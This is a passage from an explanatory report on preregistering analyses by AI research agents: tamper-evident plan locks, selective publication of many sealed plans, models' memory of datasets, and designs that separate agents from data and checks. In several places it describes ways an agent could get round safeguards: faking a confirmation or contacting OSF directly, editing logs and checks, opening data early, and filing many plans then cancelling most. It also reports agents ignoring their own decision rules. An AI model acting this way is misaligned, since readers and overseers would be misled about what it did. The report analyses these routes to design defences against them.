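A later command completes the proof and reports the date of the Bitcoin block, which is the latest date the author could have written the plan. Another command checks the plan against its hash and detects a change to even one byte. This can cause false alarms because git sometimes changes line endings when it copies a file to another computer, so the tool adds a setting that prevents this.

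The author records later notes in a log, where each entry contains the hash of the previous one. Removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain, but removing the last entry does not, so the tool keeps a separate count of entries. The check on the author's own computer will still pass if she edits both the log and the count, or changes a plan and its stored hash together. Only earlier commits or copies outside her control can expose the change. The local checks mainly catch accidents, and the Bitcoin proof and the OSF registration guard against deliberate changes.

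The tool's Claude Code plugin blocks the agent's ordinary attempts to edit a frozen plan. The agent can prepare drafts for OSF, but a person normally has to type a confirmation before the tool registers them. reproducible-science describes this step as a guard against accidents, since an agent could fake the confirmation or contact OSF directly. A stronger safeguard is to keep the OSF access key where a person must approve each use.

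The documentation also states that "a timestamp bounds when something existed, never when work began", and concludes that nothing can prove an author did not run the experiment first. The claim is true of the economist's files, which her agent could have analysed at any time, but it is too strong for data that did not yet exist when she sealed the plan.

### A hundred sealed plans

A more serious weakness is that an agent can publish selectively even when every hash is correct and every date is genuine. Suppose the economist's agent writes 100 complete plans for her minimum-wage data, each with a different outcome, group of workers or statistical model. It seals all of them before opening the data, runs every analysis as planned and publishes only a plan that succeeded.

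If there is no effect and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about five of the 100 will succeed by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

Fourteen plans are enough to make a false success more likely than not. Overlap between the tests usually lowers this probability, but the agent can compensate by writing more plans.

The published plan would pass every check a reader could make on it alone, including whether it is complete, when it was dated, and whether the agent followed it. The problem is the 99 plans the reader never sees. A user who runs an agent many times and publishes one run is selecting in the same way, but here the published run also has a cryptographic certificate that makes it look more trustworthy.

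This is possible because of the hiding property. An unopened commitment looks like a string of random characters, so it reveals neither its subject nor whether it contains a plan at all. OpenTimestamps also merges hashes from many users, so the proof for one plan does not show how many others the same person submitted. The service is free and takes about a second, so one person can easily submit a hundred plans.

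A reader can at least calculate how many hidden plans would undermine a result. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05, a result with p-value p stops being significant once the number of plans exceeds 0.05/p. For the economist's p of 0.03, one hidden plan is enough, because two tests lower the threshold to 0.025. For p = 0.00001, it would take more than 5,000 plans in total. Selective opening is therefore a serious worry for results just under 0.05 and a much smaller one for an effect as large as Nakayashiki's. But the calculation accounts only for chance, and an agent with a badly designed test that reliably produces a tiny p-value needs only one plan that uses it.

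### Making the unopened plans count

Readers need to know how many plans the economist filed. They can learn this from a public registry that lists every plan when it arrives, even if the contents are still secret. The registry has to be append-only, meaning that nobody can remove or replace an entry. Its operator could link the entries by hash, as *prereg* does in its log, and regularly publish the latest hash elsewhere so that nobody can remove the most recent entries unnoticed.

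OSF does not fully meet this standard, judging by reproducible-science's account. A new registration stays pending for 48 hours unless its administrators approve it sooner. If one of them cancels it while it is pending, OSF deletes it. This is a sensible grace period for a person who spots a mistake, but an agent could register 100 plans, run all the analyses the same afternoon and have its user cancel 99 of the plans. Readers could protect themselves by accepting only analyses that began after the registration was approved, if they can verify the start time.

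The registry should also number the plans itself. If it labelled the published plan "number 37 of 100 for this project", the reader would know to ask about the others. Numbering by authors is less reliable, because the economist could start again from one in a new repository. She could also get around the registry's numbering by filing each plan under a different name or as a separate project. To prevent this, the registry could count plans by verified identity or by dataset, which are harder to multiply.

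Readers who know that 99 other plans exist still don't know what they tested, so the registry also needs a rule for opening them. OSF already has part of such a rule. Authors can keep a registration private under an embargo, but by default for at most four years. Because OSF stores the plan itself, it can publish the plan without the author's help. A registry that stored only hashes would depend on the author to supply each plan and its salt, and the author could claim to have lost them. Kasy and Spiess's rule of assuming the worst about missing results suggests that readers treat every unopened plan as a failed test of the same question unless the author shows otherwise.

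Experience with research by humans suggests that publishing plans will not be enough to get the results published. In *An Inception Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Published*, Ensinck and Lakens followed up psychology studies registered on OSF and found that a substantial share were still unpublished years later, even though anyone who looked could see that they had been registered. The researchers' reasons included lack of time as well as null results.

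Agents could do better here, because reporting a result takes them almost no effort. If a plan already contains the code that produces its verdict, the software can post "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive" to the registry as soon as the analysis ends, without anyone writing a paper. A plan that nobody ran would stay listed with a reason. The *prereg* tool partly does this by keeping a withdrawn draft in its report with the author's explanation. According to its documentation, the tool cannot verify that the author really dropped the plan.

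Once readers know the number of plans, they can correct for it. With 100 plans, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005, which keeps the chance of even one false success at or below 5%. Under the stricter threshold, a study would need about 2.4 times as many observations to detect the same effect with the usual 80% probability. The economist cannot collect more data on past employment, so she would do better to file a few well-chosen plans than 100 speculative ones.

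The correction should cover only plans that bear on the same claim. Filing 30 plans on rent control should not make the economist's minimum-wage test stricter. But if she can decide afterwards which plans belong together, she can shrink the group until her result is significant again. She should therefore name each plan's group when she files it, and the registry should show the whole group beside any published result.

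A registry records filed plans but not every analysis an agent runs. If the economist's agent tried many analyses and then filed a plan for the one that worked best, the registry would show one plan and one success. To rule this out, a reader needs either evidence that the agent had not seen the data before it filed the plan or a certified record of every computation that used the data.

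## What "before seeing the data" means for a language model

It is hard to show that an AI research agent had not seen the data when it filed its plan. For a human researcher, "before seeing the data" usually means before opening the file. An agent can have information about the contents of a file it has never opened, because its language model was trained on public text that may include the dataset or papers about it. Data can be unseen in four senses, and each requires different evidence.

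| State of the data | Example | Evidence that could establish it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not exist yet | Employment after a wage rise that has not taken effect | An outside timestamp on the plan, earlier than the events | Very little, if the plan is complete |
| They exist, but nobody has them in usable form | Payroll returns that no office has compiled | A release calendar and a list of everyone with early access | Leaks |
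| Other people have them, but the agent has no access | A file on a data custodian's server | The custodian's access records | Published results, copies elsewhere, hints from the user |
| The agent has access but says it has not looked | A file in the agent's working folder | A complete log that neither the agent nor its user can edit | All of the above, and sessions outside the log |

Without such a log, the last condition rests on the agent's word, which is just more text from the model.

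Prior knowledge can be harmless. If the economist's agent has read forty studies of past minimum-wage increases, it can use them to plan a test on next year's employment figures. The 5% error rate still holds, because nothing in those studies depends on chance variation in next year's figures. Prior knowledge becomes a problem when the plan reflects chance variation in the same data the agent will analyse. Suppose teenagers in small firms happened to lose jobs in this sample and a published paper reported it. An agent whose model learned from that paper can "predict" the result and confirm it in the same data, which is HARKing even though someone else searched the data years earlier.

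### What models remember

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested memory directly by removing every example of one category from well-known datasets and asking Claude Opus 4.6 to label the removed rows. For the iris dataset, a table of flower measurements, the model was given labelled rows for two species and asked to classify the third. A method that learns only from the examples can never give the missing label, and all eight standard methods scored zero. Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly for iris and a breast cancer dataset, and to a large extent for two others, so it must have already memorized them. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 could generate the whole iris dataset.

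Models can memorize economic data too. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that GPT-4o could recall US unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point and, for some dates, the exact level of the S&P 500 stock index. Recall was better for prominent stocks and recent periods, and the researchers found none after the model's training cutoff of October 2023. The economist's county-level figures are more obscure, so a model is less likely to have memorized them row by row, but it could still have learned the published findings.

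Other tests found that models had memorized little or none of the data. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) found no evidence that any of three models could reproduce rows from the study's datasets, although the models were familiar with some of the datasets' general features. The study chose two of the datasets with the models' cutoff dates in mind, so the result is weaker evidence about old and famous tables.

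In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, researchers removed identifying details from the data and code of 54 papers and asked agents to name each paper. Claude Code gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for six of them, and Codex did so for none. The agents were also about as good at reproducing results from papers published after their training cutoffs as from earlier ones. This is reassuring, but the agents were running existing code, and memory can have more influence on an agent that is choosing which analysis to run.

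A failed memory test cannot prove that a model doesn't know something. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) notes that a failure shows only that one way of asking did not work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues likewise treat any recall they find as a minimum for what the model remembers.

### Other routes to the same knowledge

An agent can also learn about the data from its context, the text available to it while it works. The team that anonymised the 54 papers included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Both agents recognised all ten as impossible. When the researchers added the published paper to the files, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, mainly because the agents took the expected number from the paper. An agent could be influenced in the same way if it writes a plan with last year's report in its folder or searches the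 web for background.

Many agents also save notes between sessions. A note such as "no effect for adults, try teenagers" carries a result into a session whose own log shows no earlier analysis of the data. The user can also carry over what they learned from a disappointing result without leaving a file, by restarting the agent and rewording the request.

### Telling a model to forget

Instructing a model to ignore what it knows is simple but may not work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters covered by its training data. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, accuracy was 40%.

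Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. Some questions were settled before the earliest training cutoff among the models, and others after the latest. Telling the models to use nothing from 2023 onwards removed only 48% of their advantage on the older questions. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger advantage than the other models, even though their written reasoning was free of forbidden information 98.8% of the time.

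To check whether the newer questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from late 2024, a period that DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered and GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known. Reading an agent's reasoning for signs of prior knowledge therefore isn't enough to show that it wrote its plan without knowing the results.

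Another remedy is to disguise the data. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trade stocks, replaces company names and dates with aliases. When the agent requests data, the software translates the aliases back, fetches the real figures and disguises the answer. This removes the obvious cues, but a model can still identify the data from the remaining content. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter of 2018 from an earnings call with names, numbers, places and dates removed. It also named the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call that Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested.

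They also define what successful forgetting would require. Let θ be the trained model, and θₜ the same model trained only on information available up to time t. A task Q is safe if both give the same answer:

δ_θ(Q) = δ_θₜ(Q)

where δ is the answer the model gives. For a locked plan, Q is the request to write the plan, and t is a date before the data or any results from them became public. Usually nobody has θₜ, so nobody can make the comparison. Some researchers now train models on text in date order to fill this gap. For an ordinary model, a plan to study teenagers in small firms could equally come from sound economic reasoning or from a remembered result.

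### How human researchers declare what they know

Human researchers face a milder form of this problem when they preregister an analysis of existing data. PCI Registered Reports, a service that reviews registered reports independently of journals, assigns each study one of six levels of protection against bias:

- **Level 6:** the data do not exist yet.
- **Level 5:** the authors can prove that they have not accessed the data.
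- **Level 4:** they certify this themselves.
- **Level 3:** they have access but certify that they have not observed the data.
- **Level 2:** they have observed some of the data, but not all the key variables.
- **Level 1:** they have observed the key variables but not run the planned analyses on them.

At the two lowest levels, authors usually need extra safeguards, such as a stricter significance threshold, an analyst who does not know which group is which, or results reported under many reasonable specifications. A study with several datasets receives the lowest level that applies to any of them. If the authors already know the results of the planned analyses, the service will not consider the study.

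Journals vary in how much prior knowledge they allow. Under the journal EBT's *Preregistration categories*, authors declare how far they have seen or analysed the data, and the editor decides the level. The journal's *Our workflow for Registered Reports submissions* allows authors to register a systematic review even if they know the existing studies well enough to predict the result.

These levels depend mainly on access, which is a fair guide to what a person knows but can be a poor guide to what an agent knows. The economist might prove from server records that her agent never opened the file, which would earn Level 5, even though the model knows the published result, which should disqualify the study. An agent's plan therefore needs separate declarations about access and knowledge. The knowledge declaration should list the model version, its cutoff and release dates, any documents and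 notes in its context, all earlier runs on the question, and the results of any memory tests.

A vendor's published cutoff date is an unverified statement about the training data, as *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* points out, and each new version of a model needs its own assessment. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) uses 2,226 economic and policy facts to estimate where each model's knowledge ends and where the model claims it ends, and compares both with the cutoff the model gives when asked and the one its vendor publishes. The model's release date is a safer choice, and *Fake Date Tests* (2026) recommends it because nothing later can be in the training data.

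Memory tests can reveal exposure but cannot rule it out. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks the model to recall whether an outcome went up or down, then uses a regression to check whether its forecasts are more informative where its recall is stronger. Before the agent plans anything, the economist could run a simpler check by asking a separate copy of the model what a study of these counties found. If it gave a correct, specific answer, she could not call the test blind.

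### Three hard cases

Suppose the economist dislikes her agent's result and starts a fresh copy with no memory of the first. The copy has not seen the result, but she restarted because of it. If she adds "look at teenagers this time", the first result has shaped the new plan. Even if she gives no hint, she is selecting among results if she restarts until something works. The fresh copy's plan is blind to the first result only if no notes, files or hints carried it over, and readers need a report of both runs. A restart after a crash that revealed no result is harmless. Under these conditions, fresh copies can even be useful, because human teams seldom have a spare analyst to prepare and disguise the data, whereas one agent can do this while another writes the plan.

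The second case is a plan written after the agent has read the variable names and summary statistics. The agent can read some summaries without raising the false-positive rate. Suppose it sees one sorted list of minimum wages and another of employment figures, but not which values belong to the same county. It then knows the average and extremes of each list but nothing about how wages and employment are related. If every pairing is equally likely when there is no effect, and the planned test compares the real pairing with random shuffles, the false-positive rate stays at or below 5% whatever the agent chose after reading the lists.

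A table of average employment in high-wage and low-wage counties almost gives the result. A table of employment by year can do the same if the minimum wage rose everywhere at once. PCI Registered Reports uses a simpler rule and counts a variable as observed once researchers have seen its raw values. This rule is stricter than the mathematics requires, but easier to check.

Even a summary that seems safe to show a language model can lead it to recall data it has memorized. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) tested whether models were retrieving known chemical measurements from memory. When a model got the first digit of a value right, it also got the second right 87% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Hiding the name of the property lowered the rate only to 83%, apparently because the models worked out the property from the other numbers in the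 prompt.

The hardest case is a famous public cohort, a group of people whose records many teams have already analysed. The hash, timestamp and access log can all be genuine even when the model has already learned the main findings. The model may also have memorised some of the records. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports a test on MIMIC-III, a widely used database of intensive-care records. Me-LLaMA, a medical model, reproduced 30-token stretches of the database (a token is a word or part of a word) at a rate of 15.32%, compared with 0.10% for the general model Llama 2. An agent built on a specialised model therefore needs closer scrutiny when it analyses data from that specialty.

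Medical researchers could still analyse such a cohort under the safeguards for Levels 1 and 2, but calling the analysis "preregistered before seeing the data" would be misleading. Testing the result in a second cohort, as CONFIRM does, helps only if the model has not also been exposed to information about that cohort.

### Preregistering for the next model

When a language model serves as the measuring instrument, its answers are the data. A researcher might ask a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a diet programme, and reword the prompt until the programme seems to work. Ordinary preregistration gives little protection, because she can collect the answers first and register the successful prompt afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose making her wait for a model that does not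 exist yet:

1. Settle the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

The rule has to let an outsider decide whether any new model qualifies. It can set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score or a limit on unusable answers. It should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family of models.

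Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. The researchers presumed that people wrote all of them, because public chatbots came later. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of consecutive food-diary days, with no diet programme in between, and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in 49 pairs. The researchers tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 11 configurations: six prompt wordings, two changes to randomness settings and three versions that sent items in batches of ten.

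A configuration counted as a hack if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. The study used fixed thresholds instead of p-values because a p-value makes little sense for the reviews. If the true share of AI-written reviews is zero, a single "AI" label already contradicts the null hypothesis. For the diaries, statistical significance would have required the model to choose the second day 59% of the time.

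| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks across all models | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Preregistered test: hacks on the previous model | 1 | 6 |
| Preregistered test: hacks that failed on the new model | 1 | 5 |

In the published scores for the diaries, configurations that were not hacks on one model became hacks on the next in 31 of 129 cases (24%), barely less than the 27% of hacks that carried over. Tuning a prompt on the old model therefore gave almost no advantage on the new one, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. But the similarity also suggests that many of the 44 hacks were chance fluctuations around a low threshold. Only two of them reached 59%. Chance results tend to disappear on any repetition, so they are an easy test for the protocol.

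On the peer reviews, a harder test, 26% of hacks carried over to the next model, while 10% of other configurations (16 of 163) became hacks on it, so some of the bias transferred. When a prompt presented ten reviews at once, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 each labelled 3% of reviews as AI-written, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13%.

Thomas and colleagues registered their plan on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model was Grok 4.20, and six of the seven configurations that had hacked GPT 5.4 failed on it. They say the later models did not exist when they registered, but this is doubtful for Grok 4.20. They took release dates from OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models, which dates Grok 4.20 to 31 March. Oracle's *Use xAI Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent in OCI Generative AI* (2026) gives a release date of 24 March, and the model catalogue Sim lists versions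 from 10 March. Someone could therefore have tuned prompts against it before the registration, although nothing suggests that the researchers did. The result does not depend on Grok, since all seven configurations failed on the next eligible model, Claude Opus 4.7. Future rules should use the date of a model's first public release anywhere.

A determined researcher can improve her odds of getting a hack past the protocol by choosing carefully which configuration to register. Thomas and colleagues simulated a researcher who registered the highest-scoring configuration, or the one that had worked on the most models so far, and the protocol still stopped at least 60% of hacks. When they considered one company's models at a time, it stopped at least 50%, though some of those groups were small. They also created real differences in the diary data by resampling it, and found that moving to the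 next model detected these differences about as often as measuring again with the same model.

The median wait was only 10.3 days. Waiting without registering would not have worked, because four of the six models released after the registration still produced a hack in at least one configuration.

The experiment covers only two-way classification of 100 items per task, and the protocol doesn't catch hacks that also work on the new model. A more basic limit is that the new model is applied to the same texts, so the protocol guards against analyses that exploit one model's quirks but not against those that exploit a chance pattern in the texts. If 60 of 100 dieters happened to eat less on the second day, every accurate model would find that, however recently it came out.

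### Waiting for new data

An agent that analyses ordinary data needs the data to come after the plan. The economist's agent could lock its code in October and run it on the following year's employment figures. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes LiveMacroEval, which tests forecasts in the same order. Models predict economic indicators before the official figures come out, so they cannot have memorised the figures.

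Her plan would need a rule for eligible data similar to the one for eligible models. The rule should name the statistical release, the counties and the period, specify whether the first published estimate or a later revision counts, and cover a late or cancelled release. If a language model will do any work after the lock, such as classifying job advertisements, the plan should name a model version released before the new data and deny that version web access. If only code will run, the model's memory no longer matters, because the model could not have learned the new figures.

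A recent dataset can serve a similar purpose when waiting is impractical. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) included a table of California prices released in 2026, too late for any of its models to have trained on it. The paper used the table as a check on memorisation and found no systematic difference from its other datasets. Recent data protect a locked plan less well than data that do not exist yet, because the agent or its user could have downloaded them before registering.

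New data take time to accumulate. The language-model protocol needed about ten days, but a minimum wage increase may take a year or more to show its effects, and only a few states may raise their minimum wage in that time. *Fake Date Tests* describes a similar problem in forecasting, where too few figures have come out since the models' release to support a confident verdict. The world may also change in the meantime. If the effect on teenagers does not appear next year, the original finding may have been luck, or employers may now respond differently.

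Waiting for new data doesn't help with questions about past events. If the economist wants to know what a past increase did to employment, the figures already exist. A blind test then requires records that never became public, held by someone other than her or her agent until the plan is locked.

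## Who approves the plan, holds the data and runs the code

A locked plan restrains an agent only if the agent cannot get around the lock. Suppose the economist's agent writes the plan, keeps the data in its working folder, runs the code and stores the log. It could open the data early or change the script, and nobody else could stop it. If it has write access to the checks, it could change those too. The lock's strength therefore depends on how well the agent is separated from whatever it is locked out of, which may mean giving some of these jobs to another person, another organisation or a computer the agent cannot alter.

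The table lists six designs, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What it prevents | What it only records | Whom a reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to preregister | Nothing by force | A plan in the user's own files | The agent and its user |
| Log of hypotheses and evidence | Verdicts that skip the required steps | The order of hypotheses, tests and changes of mind | The agent's judgement of its evidence, and whoever stores the log |
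| Refusal to run | Runs under a plan with unrecorded changes | Amendments to the plan | Whoever controls the software that starts the runs |
| Human approval before results | Estimates or papers that nobody approved | The approvers' decisions | The approvers |
| Separate data holder | Early access to the data and, if the holder runs the code, unplanned analyses | Every plan and request | The data holder |
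| Certified computation | Unlogged tests on encrypted data | The order and result of every test | The data owner and at least one of several servers |

### Telling the agent to preregister

The easiest design is to instruct the agent. K-Dense's *Introducing Science Superpowers* describes a free set of 15 "skills", folders of written instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. K-Dense, a company that builds AI research software, adapted them from a set that teaches programming agents to write tests before code. An index of the skills loads at the start of each session, so the user doesn't have to remember to ask for a plan.

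The central rule is "no confirmatory claim without a pre-registered prediction first". The agent first agrees a precise question with the user, and may not load the data until the user approves that question. It then records in a git commit its hypotheses, the exact analysis, the predicted direction, the decision rule and the result that would prove the hypotheses wrong. After that, it must label any unregistered analysis as exploratory. Another skill includes an instruction to send the result to a sceptical reviewer before reporting it.

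K-Dense calls the approval step a hard gate, but the gate is only text that the model reads, and an agent that ignores it can still open the file. K-Dense also treats the commit as proof that the prediction came first, although the commit's date comes from the user's own computer. The announcement reports no test of whether agents comply. Claude Code often ignored decision rules it had written itself in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason to doubt that they do. The instructions are still worth having because they take almost no effort to add and may help a user who wants an honest analysis but wouldn't have thought of writing a plan.

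### Logging hypotheses and evidence

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, wanted to make an agent's reasoning visible. They cite an analysis of agents' records which found that agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of cases and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only about a quarter. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives the agent software tools for recording its work as it goes:

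1. The agent proposes a hypothesis with a testable prediction and the probability that it is true.
2. It runs a test and attaches the result as evidence. If the evidence comes from a computation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the set-up and the result are sound.
3. If it certifies the evidence, it states a new probability and gives its reasons. Otherwise the probability stays the same.
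4. It can mark the hypothesis "supported" once the probability reaches 0.8, or "refuted" once it falls to 0.2. It can also shelve a hypothesis as "dormant" if it gives a reason.

Each action adds an entry to a log, and each entry contains the hash of the previous one. The software never overwrites an entry, and it works out the current state of a hypothesis by replaying the log. The agent can refine a hypothesis or merge several into one only if the originals already have evidence or a verdict.

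Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three questions in materials science, each about which crystal structure a particular simulation model favours for a family of compounds, and why. In one run, an agent built on GPT-5.5 proposed 16 hypotheses, settled all of them, and ended with a general rule that it gave a probability of 0.97. In another, it gave a probability of 0.50 to the hypothesis that the electronic states of two metals had to be compatible, then refuted it when the evidence lowered the probability to 0.14. A refined version also failed, falling from 0.58 to 0.18. A finished paper might have left out both failures. The agent also checked each final rule on compounds it had not examined when it formed the rule, a test that gives stronger evidence than a good fit to the original compounds.

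The researchers also ran an ordinary planning agent with the same model and computing tools, running each agent three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicit changes of belief. But it had no tool for recording beliefs, so the comparison mainly shows that an agent will write its beliefs down when the software requires it. The comparison did not measure which agent's conclusions were more accurate.

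The weak point is that the agent certifies its own evidence and chooses its own probabilities. The software rejects a "supported" verdict if the probability is below 0.80, but it cannot check whether the evidence justifies the probability. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say that the agent may have been right to be confident, or may not have tested these hypotheses severely enough. They suggest that a separate auditing agent or automatic checks could review the evidence.

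The log also omits any results the agent doesn't attach. In one run with an older model, GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any of them. The log sits in the run's own folder, so anyone who controls that folder could rebuild the chain of hashes unless an outsider holds a copy. The agent must state a prediction before testing it but doesn't have to fix the analysis, so the protocol is more like a laboratory notebook than a locked plan.

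### Refusing to run

Software can go further and block an analysis from starting if it doesn't match the plan. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, used such a lock in a study of how well language models test software. Otterson's software inserted small faults into a program, and one model wrote tests for that program. A second model, the critic, saw which faults the tests had missed and wrote more tests to catch them. Otterson wanted to know whether the critic would catch more faults if it came from a different company than the first model.

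Otterson committed the protocol as a machine-readable file before paying for any runs. The command that starts a run compares the file with the latest committed copy and stops if a single byte differs. Otterson could still change the protocol by committing a new version, but each change would leave a record. The study logged ten numbered amendments and one change to the prompts. For a second experiment, Otterson also published the protocol before writing the software that would run it, so that outsiders could keep their own copies.

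The second experiment's software also limited Otterson's choice of which runs counted. Before each critic began, the software checked that the starting tests still gave their recorded result. This check failed once, so the software discarded that whole set of runs and required a replacement, as the protocol specified.

None of this caught the study's worst error, which came from a limit of 16,000 tokens per reply. The same-company critic wrote longer replies, the limit cut some of them off, and the software gave the broken tests no credit. As a result, the critic from the other company appeared in the first experiment to catch 217 faults that the same-company critic missed, with none the other way round (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). The lock could not detect the error because the protocol file had not changed. An adversarial review of the finished analysis found it. Otterson repaired the software and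 repeated the affected runs, except for one program that never produced a valid replacement. The advantage shrank to five faults against none (p = 0.0625), which missed the registered threshold.

Otterson controlled both the lock and the runs, so the lock was self-discipline. To restrain a research agent, the comparison program would have to run where the agent cannot modify it. It should also compare the plan with a copy in a registry, since an agent that can commit files could otherwise update the "latest" version itself.

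### Human approval before results

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a system called Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research (HLER). Language models propose questions, criticise the study design and draft the paper, while fixed R code prepares the data and calculates the estimates. A person must approve the research question, then the identification strategy (the argument for reading a correlation as cause and effect) and finally publication. The person makes the first two decisions before seeing the estimates, which Zhu and colleagues compare to preregistration that the software enforces.

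HLER ran 100 times on four datasets, which included modern health surveys and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. It was compared with 100 runs of a system that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but let the model write its own data code and needed no human approval. Three experts judged every run.

| | HLER | No gates or fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| The data could not answer the question | 17% | 63% |
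| The design did not support a causal claim | 35% | 69% |
| The text, results or references were inconsistent or unsupported | 22% | 71% |
| Counted as a failed run | 16% | 72% |

The last row, the study's headline result, makes HLER's research look better than it was. When a person refused to publish a flawed study, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success, because the flaw had not reached readers. As a result, 35 HLER runs had an inadequate design but only 16 counted as failures, so at least 19 flawed runs counted as successes. That is a reasonable way to count if the aim is to protect readers, but the separate criteria are a better measure of research quality. HLER still did much better on all three. The experts were not told which system had produced a run, although a record that ended with a human refusal could only have come from HLER.

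One refusal concerned a study of whether a rural health insurance scheme in China reduced inflammation. It compared rural people, who were eligible, with urban people, who were not. This comparison was valid only if the two groups had followed similar trends before the scheme began, and the fixed code showed that they had not. The model's early drafts played this down and presented smaller samples as a possible fix. The problem was given more weight in later rounds of review, and the person in charge declined to publish.

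A smaller experiment tested the gates and the fixed code separately and together, with 20 runs for each combination. Four runs failed with both, seven with the fixed code alone, nine with the gates alone and 14 with neither. The fixed code alone achieved most of the improvement, and chance could easily explain the difference between four failures and seven. Zhu and colleagues think each safeguard contributes independently, but the experiment was too small to show how much the gates add.

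The study also did not measure false positives or selective reporting, which preregistration is meant to address. HLER's agents profile the data before they propose questions, so a person may approve a question that came from patterns in the data. A user can also repeat a run for $0.80 to $1.50 each time and publish the one she likes best, and the gates cannot stop this unless the approvers know about the other runs.

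Human attention is limited, so Zhu and colleagues also modelled how a supervisor should divide it between a gate and general oversight. The best share for the gate is

λ* = (1/ψ_A) log(χnψ_A / ψ_Z)

where n is the number of candidate outputs at that stage and χ describes how closely their quality clusters. The terms ψ_A and ψ_Z measure how productive attention is at the gate and in general oversight. If χnψ_A is no greater than ψ_Z, the model recommends having no gate at all. Because of the logarithm, an agent that produces ten times as many candidates needs more attention at the gate, but much less than ten times as much. This depends on an assumption that attention at the gate is very efficient at reducing the burden of many candidates. The experiment did not test that assumption or measure how long the approvers spent on their decisions.

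### Could registered reports work for agents?

HLER's first two gates resemble the first stage of a registered report, but the approver is part of the project. Registered reports add outside reviewers and a promise to publish, and in psychology research done by humans, they were associated with far fewer positive results.

AI researchers have been slow to adopt registered reports even for their own work. Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist, surveyed the top 20 AI journals for a column in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. The column's newest reference dates from 2019, so journals may have changed since. Gundersen's explanation was that the field publishes mainly through conferences with one deadline and one round of review, while a registered report needs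 two rounds. A team might also have its plan accepted and then fail to finish the experiment in time. He considered the format unsuitable for exploratory work and too slow for novel ideas, but found no general case against it and wanted journals to offer it.

An HLER run takes 20 to 25 minutes, so an agent would seldom miss the second deadline. Waiting for reviewers would become the longest part of the study.

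The number of plans is a bigger obstacle. One copy of HLER running continuously could complete 58 to 72 studies a day. If two reviewers each spent an hour on every plan, one day's plans would take them a combined 115 to 144 hours. Journals could limit the number of plans per author, or let software reject incomplete plans before a person reads them. They could also approve a template for a common type of study, so reviewers would only have to check what the agent filled in. Leaving some plans unreviewed would bias the literature less than leaving results unpublished, because nobody knows the results when the plans are submitted.

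Language models could review every plan, but the evidence on their judgement is mixed. HLER's model reviewers were slow to recognise how serious the flaw in the insurance study was. Balani and Panda's model, when asked for brutal criticism, doubted even a strong, real effect. Otterson had better results with reviews by other models, which exposed the cut-off replies and found a design flaw in the first experiment. Each critic had started from a different set of tests, and Otterson designed the second experiment to correct this.

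Finding a fault is easier than certifying that a plan has none, so this success does not show that a model can approve plans alone. Otterson also cites research suggesting that models increasingly make the same errors, in which case a model reviewer may miss what the agent missed. An agent could also submit hundreds of slightly different plans until a model accepted one. It therefore seems better to use models for screening and have a person who can see how many earlier versions failed make the final decision on important studies.

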